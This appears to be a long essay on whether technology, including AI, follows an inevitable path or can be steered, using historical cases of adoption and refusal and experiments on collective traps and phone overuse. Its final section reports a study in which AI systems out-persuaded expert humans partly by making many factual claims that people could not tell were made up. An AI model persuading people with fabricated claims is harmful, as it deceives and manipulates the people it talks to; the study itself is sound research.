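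Drago thinks decisions made a large difference in this case. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who did not expect a return. He concludes that general AI is decades closer than it would otherwise have been. "Decades" is a guess, because nobody can observe the alternative history and another laboratory might have published something similar a year or two later. These decisions more plausibly changed when such systems would be built than whether they ever would be.

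### Societies that developed apart

Aztec and Spanish societies provide a better test of inevitability than inventors who read the same journals, because the two societies developed in isolation from each other. Barnett and colleagues write that they had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Yet both had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids, dyed cotton, currency and stone monuments, as well as a king, a nobility and tax officials.

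Some of the other parallels they cite are weaker. Both societies used zero, but Spain had acquired it from India through the Arab world. Writing in Mesopotamia, Egypt and China may not be three fully separate inventions either. Klimscha, Hansen and Renn, in *Contextualising Ancient Technology*, describe an old dispute among archaeologists over whether innovations spread outwards from the Near East. They reject the idea that the surrounding regions were static and only received innovations, but find it hard to explain the spread of the wheel, alloyed metals and writing by local development and chance alone. If ideas spread between Old World civilisations, there are fewer independent cases than there are civilisations.

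The wheel is also the best-known difference between the hemispheres. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not build carts. The Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long but used no wheeled vehicles on it. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago objects that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but put loads on the animals' backs.

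A handcart saves much less labour than an ox-cart, especially on steep ground, so the usual explanation may still be largely right. But a determinist who relies on it has to give up the idea that technologies develop in a single order everywhere. If the most efficient solution depends on the local animals and terrain, societies in different places should develop different technologies. The explanation doesn't help those who believe in human control either, because the Aztecs may have gone without carts because of their surroundings, with no more choice than the Spanish had in using them.

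Drago also cites a geared device for tracking the heavens that the Greeks built in the second century BC. Nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete is another of his examples, since builders lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own, which he attributes to a lack of the competition that produces states elsewhere. These cases show that people can lose a useful technology or do without it for a very long time, but they are weaker evidence that people could do so forever.

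### Which societies may count as evidence

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about the future of AI are mostly about how technology changes over time, and much less about AI itself. If so, these disputes depend heavily on which parts of history people accept as evidence. Matthijs Maas, who is writing a series of essays on the subject, has collected cases in which premodern societies took unexpected paths. Cahokia, a city near present-day St Louis, dominated its region without writing. The Khitan, who ruled northern China, ran two systems of government side by side. Pacific islanders navigated with charts made of sticks. The Indus Valley civilisation had cities, a script, trade and monuments, but apparently much less hierarchy than the early states of its time.

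Determinists might reply that such societies were not really technological civilisations. *No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026) examines five ways of drawing that line and rejects them all. If we count only societies with familiar trappings such as stone monuments, roads and standing armies, then civilisations converge on those trappings by definition. This is a strong objection to the comparison of Aztecs and Spaniards, which relies on much the same list.

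Enduring works of art are no better as a test, because they favour people who built in stone. The Kushan built wooden towers perhaps 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning burned them down. A Spanish priest who travelled down the Amazon in the 1540s reported wooden cities that stretched for over a hundred miles. Readers dismissed his account as fantasy until recent archaeology began to support it. Maas also rejects moral standards as a test, because oppressive states invented things too, and resilience, because societies with simpler technology sometimes defeated or outlasted empires.

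Maas takes more seriously the idea that only societies on the way to the Industrial Revolution matter. Heilbroner held a similar view, that technical change before capitalism was more contingent because market forces did not yet guide it. Maas replies that historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. If the cause was cheap coal, the relevant choices were about mining, and if it was the exchange of ideas, they were about printing. He therefore recommends including a wide range of societies and weighing each case separately.

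His rule seems right as a guard against discarding awkward cases, but the cases still have to be weighed, and he accepts that recent societies similar to ours can teach us more. Cahokia shows that a complex, hierarchical society doesn't need writing, but not that such a society could have held out against a literate rival with guns. Determinists have a difficulty too, because industrialisation began in one place and spread from there, leaving no second, isolated case to compare it with. Nobody can check whether a separate civilisation would have converged on steam engines, computers or AI.

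### Different routes to the same technologies

Many who accept these divergences still expect societies to converge on the technologies that matter most. The economist Matt Clancy thinks that people can change the timing, sequence and details of invention, but that the major technologies tend to appear eventually. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise says that historical accident determines how long a detour lasts, but that the better technology eventually wins. Its example is the submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620. The supporting technology was missing, and nobody used submarines in combat for almost two more centuries. The essay accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that people can still decide who owns it and who benefits.

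The details this position sets aside can be important. *Technological inevitability* (2008) notes that the United States, Britain and France all adopted the railway but used it differently. *Water Above the Ocean* compares technological change with the end of the British Empire. American, Canadian, Australian and Indian independence may all have been inevitable, but independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, while Canada and Australia separated gradually and peacefully.

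The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as which ones eventually arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and the defence against it in year 15, leaving people exposed for five years. If they bring the defence forward to year 9, they are never exposed, although by year 15 they have the same technologies either way.

Convergence "in the end" is also hard to test. Barnett and colleagues limit their claim about control to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. They set aside nuclear power because other fuels do nearly the same job, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an edge. Drago calls the position unfalsifiable because determinists can say that a late technology was merely delayed, or that one that never comes wasn't important enough. To meet this objection, they would have to name the decisive technologies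 in advance and set a date by which each will appear. Barnett and colleagues name one, full automation, but give no date.

Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy. Solar power long cost far more than coal, but governments and investors paid for it anyway, manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply as production grew, and solar now competes on price. On this account, people changed the economic incentives that were supposed to determine their path. Barnett and colleagues could answer that energy is the easy case, since one source of electricity can replace another. Drago hopes to create a similar choice in AI, with systems that make human workers productive enough to compete with full automation. He admits he can't guarantee success. He also thinks the opportunity may not last, because the customers would be ordinary people trying to keep their jobs, and they can pay only while they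 still have wages.

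## Historical cases of adoption, refusal and abandonment

If Drago is right about solar power, governments and investors changed the direction of a technology's development. Older cases are useful for comparison because we know more about how they turned out. For each, we can ask who wanted the technology, who decided whether to use it, who could not refuse it, and whether a rival could profit if somebody did refuse. The last question matters because, under competitive selection, a refusal should fail wherever a rival gains enough from it.

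### Cars on American farms

Many American farmers hated cars when rich city people first drove them into the countryside in the early 1900s. Cars killed chickens and frightened horses, and farm women complained that it was no longer safe to drive a buggy. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (Kline and Pinch, 1996) describes nearly a decade of resistance in several states. Counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars, and Vermont required somebody to walk ahead of each car with a red flag. Farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across the roads and trapped 13 cars, and farmers in Minnesota shot a chauffeur in the back.

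The resistance faded after manufacturers ran short of rich city buyers and began designing cars for the countryside. Ford's Model T, released in late 1908, was cheap, easy to repair and high enough off the ground for rutted roads. By 1920, 30 per cent of farm households owned a car, compared with 24 per cent of other households. Manufacturers had given farmers a more suitable car to win customers, rather than to satisfy the people who dug the ditches.

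Farmers also found uses for cars that most manufacturers had not intended. In 1903 a Kansas farmer explained in a farm paper how to jack up the rear axle and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller or a pump. Others used their cars to drive saws, hay balers and washing machines. When the paper asked seven manufacturers about this in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or gears. Farmers carried on anyway, and at least 22 companies later sold kits for turning a car into a tractor.

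Ford publicised these uses for years. But in 1916 it told its dealers they would lose their dealerships if they converted its cars into trucks, and in 1917 it began selling its own truck. In 1918 the tractor manufacturers' association asked the government to prohibit the tractor kits. Manufacturers developed tractors and pickup trucks partly in response to what farmers were already doing with cars. Farmers gradually switched to these vehicles, and by the early 1950s they had stopped improvising with cars.

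Users can therefore influence a technology after buying it, sometimes against the maker's wishes. But not everyone in a household had the same influence. Kline and Pinch found only one woman who had adapted a car for farm work herself. Some women who had driven a horse and buggy well never learned to drive a car, so they came to depend more on men.

Refusing the car also became harder as more people owned one. Critics had warned that cars would draw people away from village schools, churches and shops, and they did. A farmer who still preferred a horse had to travel further because the neighbours had bought cars. *The Road to Autopia* quotes a working-class mother of nine in the 1920s who said her family would "rather do without clothes than give up the car".

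The telephone had a different history in the same countryside. According to *Technology's Retreat* (1987), a million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and at least a third of the farm homes that once had a telephone no longer did. Farmers did not necessarily dislike telephones, since hard times may explain much of the decline. The case still shows that a household technology can spread widely and then become less common when people stop paying for it, as the demand argument predicts.

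### Textile machines and the Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Many of them objected to how owners used the machines rather than to the machines themselves. In Nottinghamshire they attacked stocking frames, which their trade had used for about two centuries. They complained that some employers used the frames to make shoddy stockings and hired untrained workers at low rates. In Yorkshire, however, skilled cloth finishers attacked shearing frames that threatened to replace them entirely, and in Lancashire crowds attacked power looms.

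Mill owners wanted lower costs, and their customers wanted cheap cloth. The workers first petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws that restricted some machines and required apprenticeships, but in 1809 Parliament repealed those laws for the woollen trade. Unions were illegal, and most workers could not vote. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. The authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

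Competition between owners partly explains the outcome, as in the example of the ten mills. But Parliament could have imposed the same rules on every British owner. Only foreign mills could then have profited, and British industry was well ahead of them. Such rules might have lasted for years if Parliament had wanted them, so the workers' inability to refuse was partly the result of a political decision.

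The case is a problem for the claim that people collectively steer technology. The people with the most to lose also bought cloth, but their share of the cloth market was tiny compared with their stake in the work, so they could not have expressed their objection through what they bought.

### Electric power and technological momentum

Dafoe took his example of Britain's small local power systems from Thomas Hughes, who studied how electric power spread in America, Britain and Germany. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with American Heritage, Hughes attributes these small systems to Britain's many separate local councils, and says that such conditions give technology a local style. European cars, for example, were small in the 1950s partly because governments taxed engines by size and petrol was expensive.

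Large networks save capacity by pooling demand that peaks at different times. Suppose one town needs 80 megawatts by day, when its factories are running, and 30 in the evening, while its neighbour needs 30 by day and 80 in the evening. Separately they must build 160 megawatts of capacity, but together they need only 110. *Momentum* attributes the growth of giant generating plants and continental grids to these savings. Councils that kept their own stations gave them up, and industries in other countries could profit from Britain's refusal because they paid less for power. In 1926 Parliament created a national board to build a grid.

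According to Hughes, technological momentum builds up because companies own expensive plant that will last for decades, engineers have trained for one way of doing things, and banks, regulators and customers have adjusted to it. Society therefore has most influence over a technical system while it is young. Once it is mature, Hughes observes, inventors in large companies mostly make small corrections, and an inventor with a radically different system usually has to work elsewhere. He calls a part of the system that has fallen behind the rest a "reverse salient", after the military term for a lagging section of a front. Early lamp filaments were one, because they burned out quickly and Thomas Edison could not develop his lighting system further until he had solved the problem.

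Technologies gain momentum through people's efforts. Hughes's *Managing Change* describes two consulting engineers of the early twentieth century who used finance, new institutions and political power to spread a technology they cared about. Businessmen, by contrast, usually treated technology as a way to make money. If Hughes is right about the engineers, customer demand was only one of the forces behind the regional networks, since their builders also wanted to see them built.

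Hughes thought that even a mature system with momentum could change direction when accidents, disasters and changes of mind came together. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, add later phases to his scheme, in which people rearrange a mature system, fight over it or let it decline. Individual customers also kept some freedom. According to Kline's *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity* (2002), when the American government extended electricity to farms in the 1930s, many farm people opposed it, and many who accepted it bought fewer appliances than the planners had hoped.

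Hughes's idea helps explain why the control claim can be true at one time and false at another. The councils that delayed regional networks in the 1890s had only ordinary local powers. Fifty years later, no council could have taken its town off the grid without seriously harming its voters.

### What counts as restraint

Restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a feasible technology that someone has an incentive to develop. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter definition. It counts a case if somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. A company that drops a product because it loses money does not qualify.

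AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists about a dozen plausible cases that the group had not yet investigated when it last updated the list in 2023, including ozone-destroying chemicals, airships, genetically modified crops and the genetic engineering of humans.

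Geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have still prevented most of the research. For years scientists hardly wrote about the subject because a few hundred specialists kept it taboo. In 2006 a prominent scientist who edited a major climate journal did much to break the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

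Ethics committees had the power to refuse covid vaccine trials that deliberately infected volunteers. AI Impacts thinks such trials could have brought vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But a committee is blamed if it approves a trial that kills someone, and not for the people who die while a trial is delayed, so the restraint lasts whether or not it is wise.

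AI Impacts raises a serious doubt about all three cases: it's unclear who could have captured the benefits. A cooler planet would have helped billions of people, but no company could have charged them for it. If nobody stood to make much money, the temptation was smaller than the total benefit suggests, and resisting it was less impressive.

### Nuclear power

In 1974, nuclear experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. About 100 were running when Brown and Duguid looked back at the forecast in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They attribute the gap to unforeseen technical problems, environmental protest, opposition from people living near proposed sites, and the interests of coal and gas producers, all of which led to political intervention and regulation.

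Governments, utilities and many scientists wanted nuclear power. According to Brown and Duguid, some governments wanted it mainly because other countries had it, so it spread through rivalry as well as demand for electricity. Regulators and legislatures later slowed it, usually under public pressure. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, a year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided in 2011, after Fukushima, to close its plants. France kept building for longer and still gets most of its electricity from reactors.

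AI Impacts says that safety rules raised the cost of building an American nuclear plant tenfold, and that countries have sometimes lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by refusing nuclear power. How much of the cost increase regulation caused is disputed. American demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973 than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large plants expensive to finance. Utilities would probably have cancelled some orders even if nobody had protested.

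Building fewer nuclear plants also slowed their improvement. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a similar percentage each time total production doubles. If every doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, five doublings bring it down to 33 per cent of the original. An industry that stops after two doublings is stuck at 64 per cent, so its product looks expensive and attracts few new orders. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power after about 1970. A temporary refusal can therefore have lasting effects, because the technology never improves to the point where people might want it.

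Coal and gas companies profited from the refusal of nuclear power by selling the fuel that reactors would have replaced, and people who breathed the smoke had little say. Italian voters refused to have reactors near them, but they still use electricity from reactors because Italy imports a good deal of electricity from France. The refusal lasted even though rivals gained from it, because a country without nuclear power pays more for electricity but does not lose a war or its place in the world economy.

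### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound. The United States and the Soviet Union started their own projects. In 1964 the American government tested whether people would tolerate sonic booms by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not live with the booms indefinitely.

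Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, after a campaign by environmentalists and critics of the cost. In 1973 American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. These decisions seem to have been a victory for the quarter of the public who objected, but demand for supersonic travel was also weak. Concorde went ahead but found few buyers. Only British Airways and Air France operated it, with 14 aircraft between them, until 2003. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and most travellers preferred a cheaper ticket to a faster flight.

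The countries that went ahead therefore lost a great deal of public money, and the Americans gave up very little. Under AI Impacts' test this is a poor example of restraint, because there was little temptation to resist. It is a better example of the demand argument, because governments pushed the technology for prestige and it failed when too few people wanted to pay for it. However, the ban on flights over land reduced the market, so we can't be sure how many customers there would have been without it.

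### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many governments then banned the cloning of human babies. No one has credibly claimed to have cloned one since. Scientists and legislators made the decision, with broad public support. The cloned child would have had the most at stake but could not have been consulted.

Medical risk explains much of the restraint on human cloning. The Scottish team made 277 cloned eggs to obtain one lamb. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys, which suggests that human cloning may be possible, but only with many failed pregnancies. Few people want human cloning, since infertile couples can use other treatments. Barnett and colleagues point out that a country that allowed it would gain nothing for decades. Cloning is therefore easy to refuse, so it is weak evidence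 that people could refuse a technology many of them wanted.

Editing the genes of embryos is a harder test of prohibition, because parents might pay for healthier children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The prohibition did not stop him, but so far few researchers have openly tried to follow him.

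### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which first limited CFC production and later ended most of it. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

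Manufacturers wanted to keep selling CFCs and at first disputed the science. A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could have profited by making CFCs cheaply for everyone else, so the negotiators restricted trade with countries that did not join. Rich countries later paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. Like the penalty in the fishing bay, these measures made it unattractive to carry on alone.

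Substitutes made the agreement much easier, because people wanted cold food rather than CFCs themselves. Once companies such as DuPont could sell other refrigerants, they could accept a ban and stay in business. Shoppers barely noticed the change. Of all the refusals here, this one did the most to overcome a real commercial incentive, but it did not require people to give up refrigerators.

The ban also held after it was violated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Unlike most technologies, making these chemicals in large quantities changes the air in a way that distant monitoring stations can measure.

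### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades warlords were equipping thousands of soldiers with them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back from firearms to swords, partly because the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a samurai. The story became the standard example of a society that gave up a superior weapon. Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) lists it as a 250-year ban, and Dafoe also relies on it.

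Historians of Japan, among them David Howell, have objected that there was no general ban on guns. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603, licensed guns and restricted where smiths could make them. But regional lords kept their stocks, samurai went on studying gunnery, and villagers used large numbers of muskets against animals that ate their crops. After the government put down a large rebellion in 1638, there was almost no fighting for two centuries, so armies had little reason to buy better guns.

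On this account, farmers still wanted guns, but armies wanted fewer because one family had defeated its rivals. The shogunate could control weapons because no lord was strong enough to gain from breaking the rules and few foreigners came near. That changed when American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan soon began to buy and copy modern weapons. Japan's response still supports Dafoe's view of competition, but the earlier period is no longer good evidence that a whole society can choose to give up a powerful weapon.

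### Who decided

| Technology | Who wanted it | Who decided | Who could not refuse | Could a rival profit from refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on farms | City motorists, later most farmers | Manufacturers and buyers, after local bans failed | People without cars | A little, by reaching more customers |
| Textile machines | Mill owners, buyers of cloth | Owners, with Parliament's support | Hand workers | Yes, other mills |
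| Large power networks (Britain) | Engineers, power companies, industry | Local councils, later Parliament | Councils, once the grid existed | Yes, industry with cheaper power |
| Nuclear power | Utilities, governments | Regulators, legislators, some voters | Neighbours of power plants of any kind | Yes, sellers of other energy |
| Supersonic airliners | Governments, aircraft makers | Legislators, airlines | Taxpayers, people under flight paths | Hardly |
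| Human cloning | Very few people | Scientists, legislators | The cloned child | Hardly |
| CFCs | Manufacturers, buyers of cooling and sprays | Governments, after talks with industry | Everyone under the ozone layer | Yes, until the treaty restricted trade |
| Firearms in Japan | Warlords, farmers | The shogunate | Lords, gunsmiths | Not while Japan was united and isolated |

People controlled the direction of technology in all eight cases, so none supports the idea that technology develops entirely by its own logic. But the people in control were nearly always a particular group, such as mill owners, regulators or a ruling family. The public as a whole came closest to deciding in Italy, where voters rejected nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, when 94 per cent of those who voted were against it. Even there, the votes came soon after nuclear disasters abroad, and they decided only what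 Italy would build.

Most of the successful refusals also relied on government. Farmers who dug ditches and workers who broke frames failed, while opponents of CFCs and nuclear power succeeded once a law, a treaty or a regulator backed them. British councils could delay large networks because they had legal powers over their streets. In each successful case, the law bound people who would have preferred to carry on, which individuals could not do by changing what they bought.

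Customers have sometimes stopped a product without a government's help. In 2000, traces of StarLink, a genetically modified maize approved only for animal feed, turned up in American food. Food companies and foreign buyers refused it, and mills turned away loads of grain for fear of contamination. According to Brown and Duguid, the company that owned StarLink had earned less than $1 million from licensing it, and the cleanup cost it hundreds of millions. Buyers could do this because ordinary maize served them just as well and a test could distinguish it from StarLink. But farmers in the Americas now grow other modified crops on an enormous scale, mostly for animal feed and other uses that shoppers don't see.

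### Missing records and mistaken motives

Technologies that people refused leave fewer traces than those they built. They have no factories to visit or users to interview, and sometimes the only evidence that anybody considered them is a memo in an archive. Verfassungsblog argues that we therefore underestimate how often restraint has happened. As an illustration, suppose people considered 100 tempting technologies and refused 40 of them. If historians know about 95 per cent of the 60 that people built but only a quarter of the 40 they refused, they will know of 57 that were built and 10 that were refused. They will conclude that people refused about 15 per cent of the technologies, rather than 40 per cent.

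The opposite mistake is to count every abandoned project as restraint. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, refusal or abandonment, and says many still need analysis. Some will turn out to be machines that did not work or cost too much. He attributes the decline of the early electric car in America partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. But batteries of that time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which may be enough to explain the decline. Nobody chose the delay in adopting sawmills in England, where investors avoided them for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

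Nuclear weapons are the best evidence on the list that restraint can survive a strong temptation. According to Verfassungsblog, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 national programmes and abandoned most of them. Under competitive selection we would expect more bombs, since a country could gain a large advantage over its neighbours by having the only one. However, several of these governments relied on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, so they gave up their own weapons without giving up all the security such weapons provide.

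It is also hard to know when a refusal is final. Belgium voted in 2003 to phase out nuclear power, and repealed the law in 2025. That year, President Trump ordered American regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. Every refusal in the table has ended or could end, while people seldom abandon a widely adopted technology for good. Determinists could call all these refusals delays, as Drago complains, but a delay may give people time to develop something better, as chemists did for refrigerators.

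How far these cases apply to other technologies depends on what makes those technologies dangerous. AI Impacts notes that it is soon obvious when somebody is building a nuclear power plant, whereas a data centre training a powerful AI system may look the same as one updating a search engine. The risk from nuclear plants is also roughly proportional to their number, so a country that builds half as many has about half the risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint only as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

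## Experiments and surveys on whether demand reflects what people want

Few shoppers cared whether their refrigerators contained CFCs, but with other products it is harder to separate what people want from the product itself. If the companies that sell a technology also create the desire for it, people may want the technology, as sales show, without directing it.

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith imagined a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. We would applaud any effort to find him these goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might ask whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith thought modern industry was often in this position, because producers create many of the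 wants they satisfy. He concluded that a want can't be urgent if somebody else has to contrive it, in a passage Lipton quotes in *The Mythology of Affluence*.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that this conclusion does not follow. He agreed that we learn nearly all our wants from other people, and thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he argued that literature isn't worthless just because nobody would want novels if nobody wrote them. He also argued that a producer can influence what people want but can't determine it, because its rivals try to persuade them too and the buyer still chooses. He thought that even if only one producer put pressure on a consumer, the example of other consumers would soon offset it.

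Hayek was right that a learned want can be important. But the demand argument also depends on wants restraining producers, and a taste for Jane Austen would not restrain a publisher who could give readers any taste he liked. Hayek granted that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine what people want, but he didn't believe they could. Experiments can test how far he was right about this, and about other consumers setting a helpful example.

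### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied products that people may use largely because others do. They recruited more than 1,000 American college students and first asked how much money each would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The researchers would later draw a random offer, which a student would receive only if it was at least the amount they had named. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, since someone who would accept $40 but asked for $60 would miss an offer of $50.

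Next the researchers asked how much students would need to be paid to leave if the other participants at their university were also getting offers to leave. Finally they asked about switching off every participant's account at once, including the student's own. Students could demand payment for this or pay to make it happen. The researchers promised to carry it out if two-thirds of the students at the university signed up.

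The table shows the results from *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary by the same economists.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they need if others also get offers | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same average with non-users included | $43 | $9 |
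| Users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |
| Users who say they would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% |

These results are evidence of a collective trap. Compared with a month in which nobody on campus uses TikTok, a month of using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user, and a month without it while the others keep using it is worth −$79. She keeps using it because quitting alone would leave her $55 worse off. Anyone who studies only her own choice will see that $55 difference and conclude that she is satisfied with TikTok.

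A student in this trap, unlike a fishing village with a trawler, gains from TikTok only once enough others have joined. If everybody left together, in principle nobody would have a reason to return. Some probably would, though, since about 70 per cent of users still put a positive value on their accounts when others were getting offers to leave.

Among non-users, 83 per cent would also pay something for everyone to leave TikTok, and 56 per cent would do so for Instagram. Like citizens who objected to Scott Alexander's ride-hailing program but never used it, they can't reduce demand by quitting, yet the product still makes them worse off.

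To check whether the students just disliked phones or technology companies, the researchers ran the same test with navigation apps. Students valued these highly even when asked about everyone losing them, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them. When the researchers asked people why they still used a platform they wished everyone would leave, the most common reason was fear of missing out. It was the main motive for 40 per cent of TikTok users and 76 per cent of Instagram users.

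The evidence for a trap is weaker for Instagram, where the average payment is small and fewer than half of users put a negative value on the platform. The TikTok answers also partly conflict, since 60 per cent of users put a negative value on it but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. A month's break shared with classmates may appeal to people who would not want to lose TikTok for good. In the working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) report that students put the chance of the campus-wide Instagram shutdown at only about 45 per cent, although those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. Students may also care more than most adults about what the people around them are doing, so the amounts may not apply to other people.

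The working paper also describes surveys about other products. Forty-four per cent of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without such brands. Among iPhone owners, 91 per cent wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. These respondents had no money at stake, so their answers are weaker evidence than the students' choices.

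Companies can profit from such traps by making it more unpleasant to go without their product. On an iPhone, messages exchanged with other kinds of phone appear in green bubbles, which some teenagers dread. The stigma can sell iPhones without making them better. Here the pressure on a buyer comes from other consumers, whom Hayek expected to protect the buyer from a producer's pressure.

### Using a phone more than one intends

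People can be in a collective trap even if they have perfect self-control. Many people also use their phones more than they mean to, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure by how much in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and used an app to record their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

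The researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes (39 per cent) less a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three. This suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

Other participants could set themselves daily time limits, most of which they could not immediately override. They got no reward for doing so, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep this feature for three weeks. Paying to restrict yourself makes little sense unless you expect to act against your own plans.

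Using these apps less today also weakens the habit later, so the long-run effect should be larger than 22 minutes. Using an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people with no self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31 per cent less. Their later summary, *Digital addiction* (2026), put the reduction at less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

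The estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants were volunteers in the first year of the pandemic. The researchers also guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Still, the estimate implies that more than two-thirds of use is not a failure of self-control. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, and cite estimates that a single platform provides benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. But such estimates usually take other people's use as given, so they miss collective traps, in which people use a platform because others do but would prefer that nobody used it.

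In March 2026 an American court found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. If the court was right, the companies created some of the demand for their own products, as Galbraith argued producers do. The experiment can't show how much, because the researchers did not vary the design of the apps.

### How long persuasion lasts

Hayek doubted that a producer could determine anyone's wants, but he wrote before AI systems could hold persuasive conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.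 The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human.

The AI systems moved people about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. By the same comparison, randomly recruited members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and championship debaters 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Their score rose to 9.7 at most after they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

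The AI systems seem to have had an advantage mainly because they provided more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Buyers who choose between rival offers, as Hayek imagined, need to be better at telling who is making things up than these participants were.

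The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do with money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by less than 7 pence, while an AI system increased it by 21 pence.

These effects had mostly disappeared when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically after ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the first £1, people from the donation experiment got another, and those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than the others. So one conversation with an AI can strongly influence an immediate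 decision but has little lasting effect on what people want.

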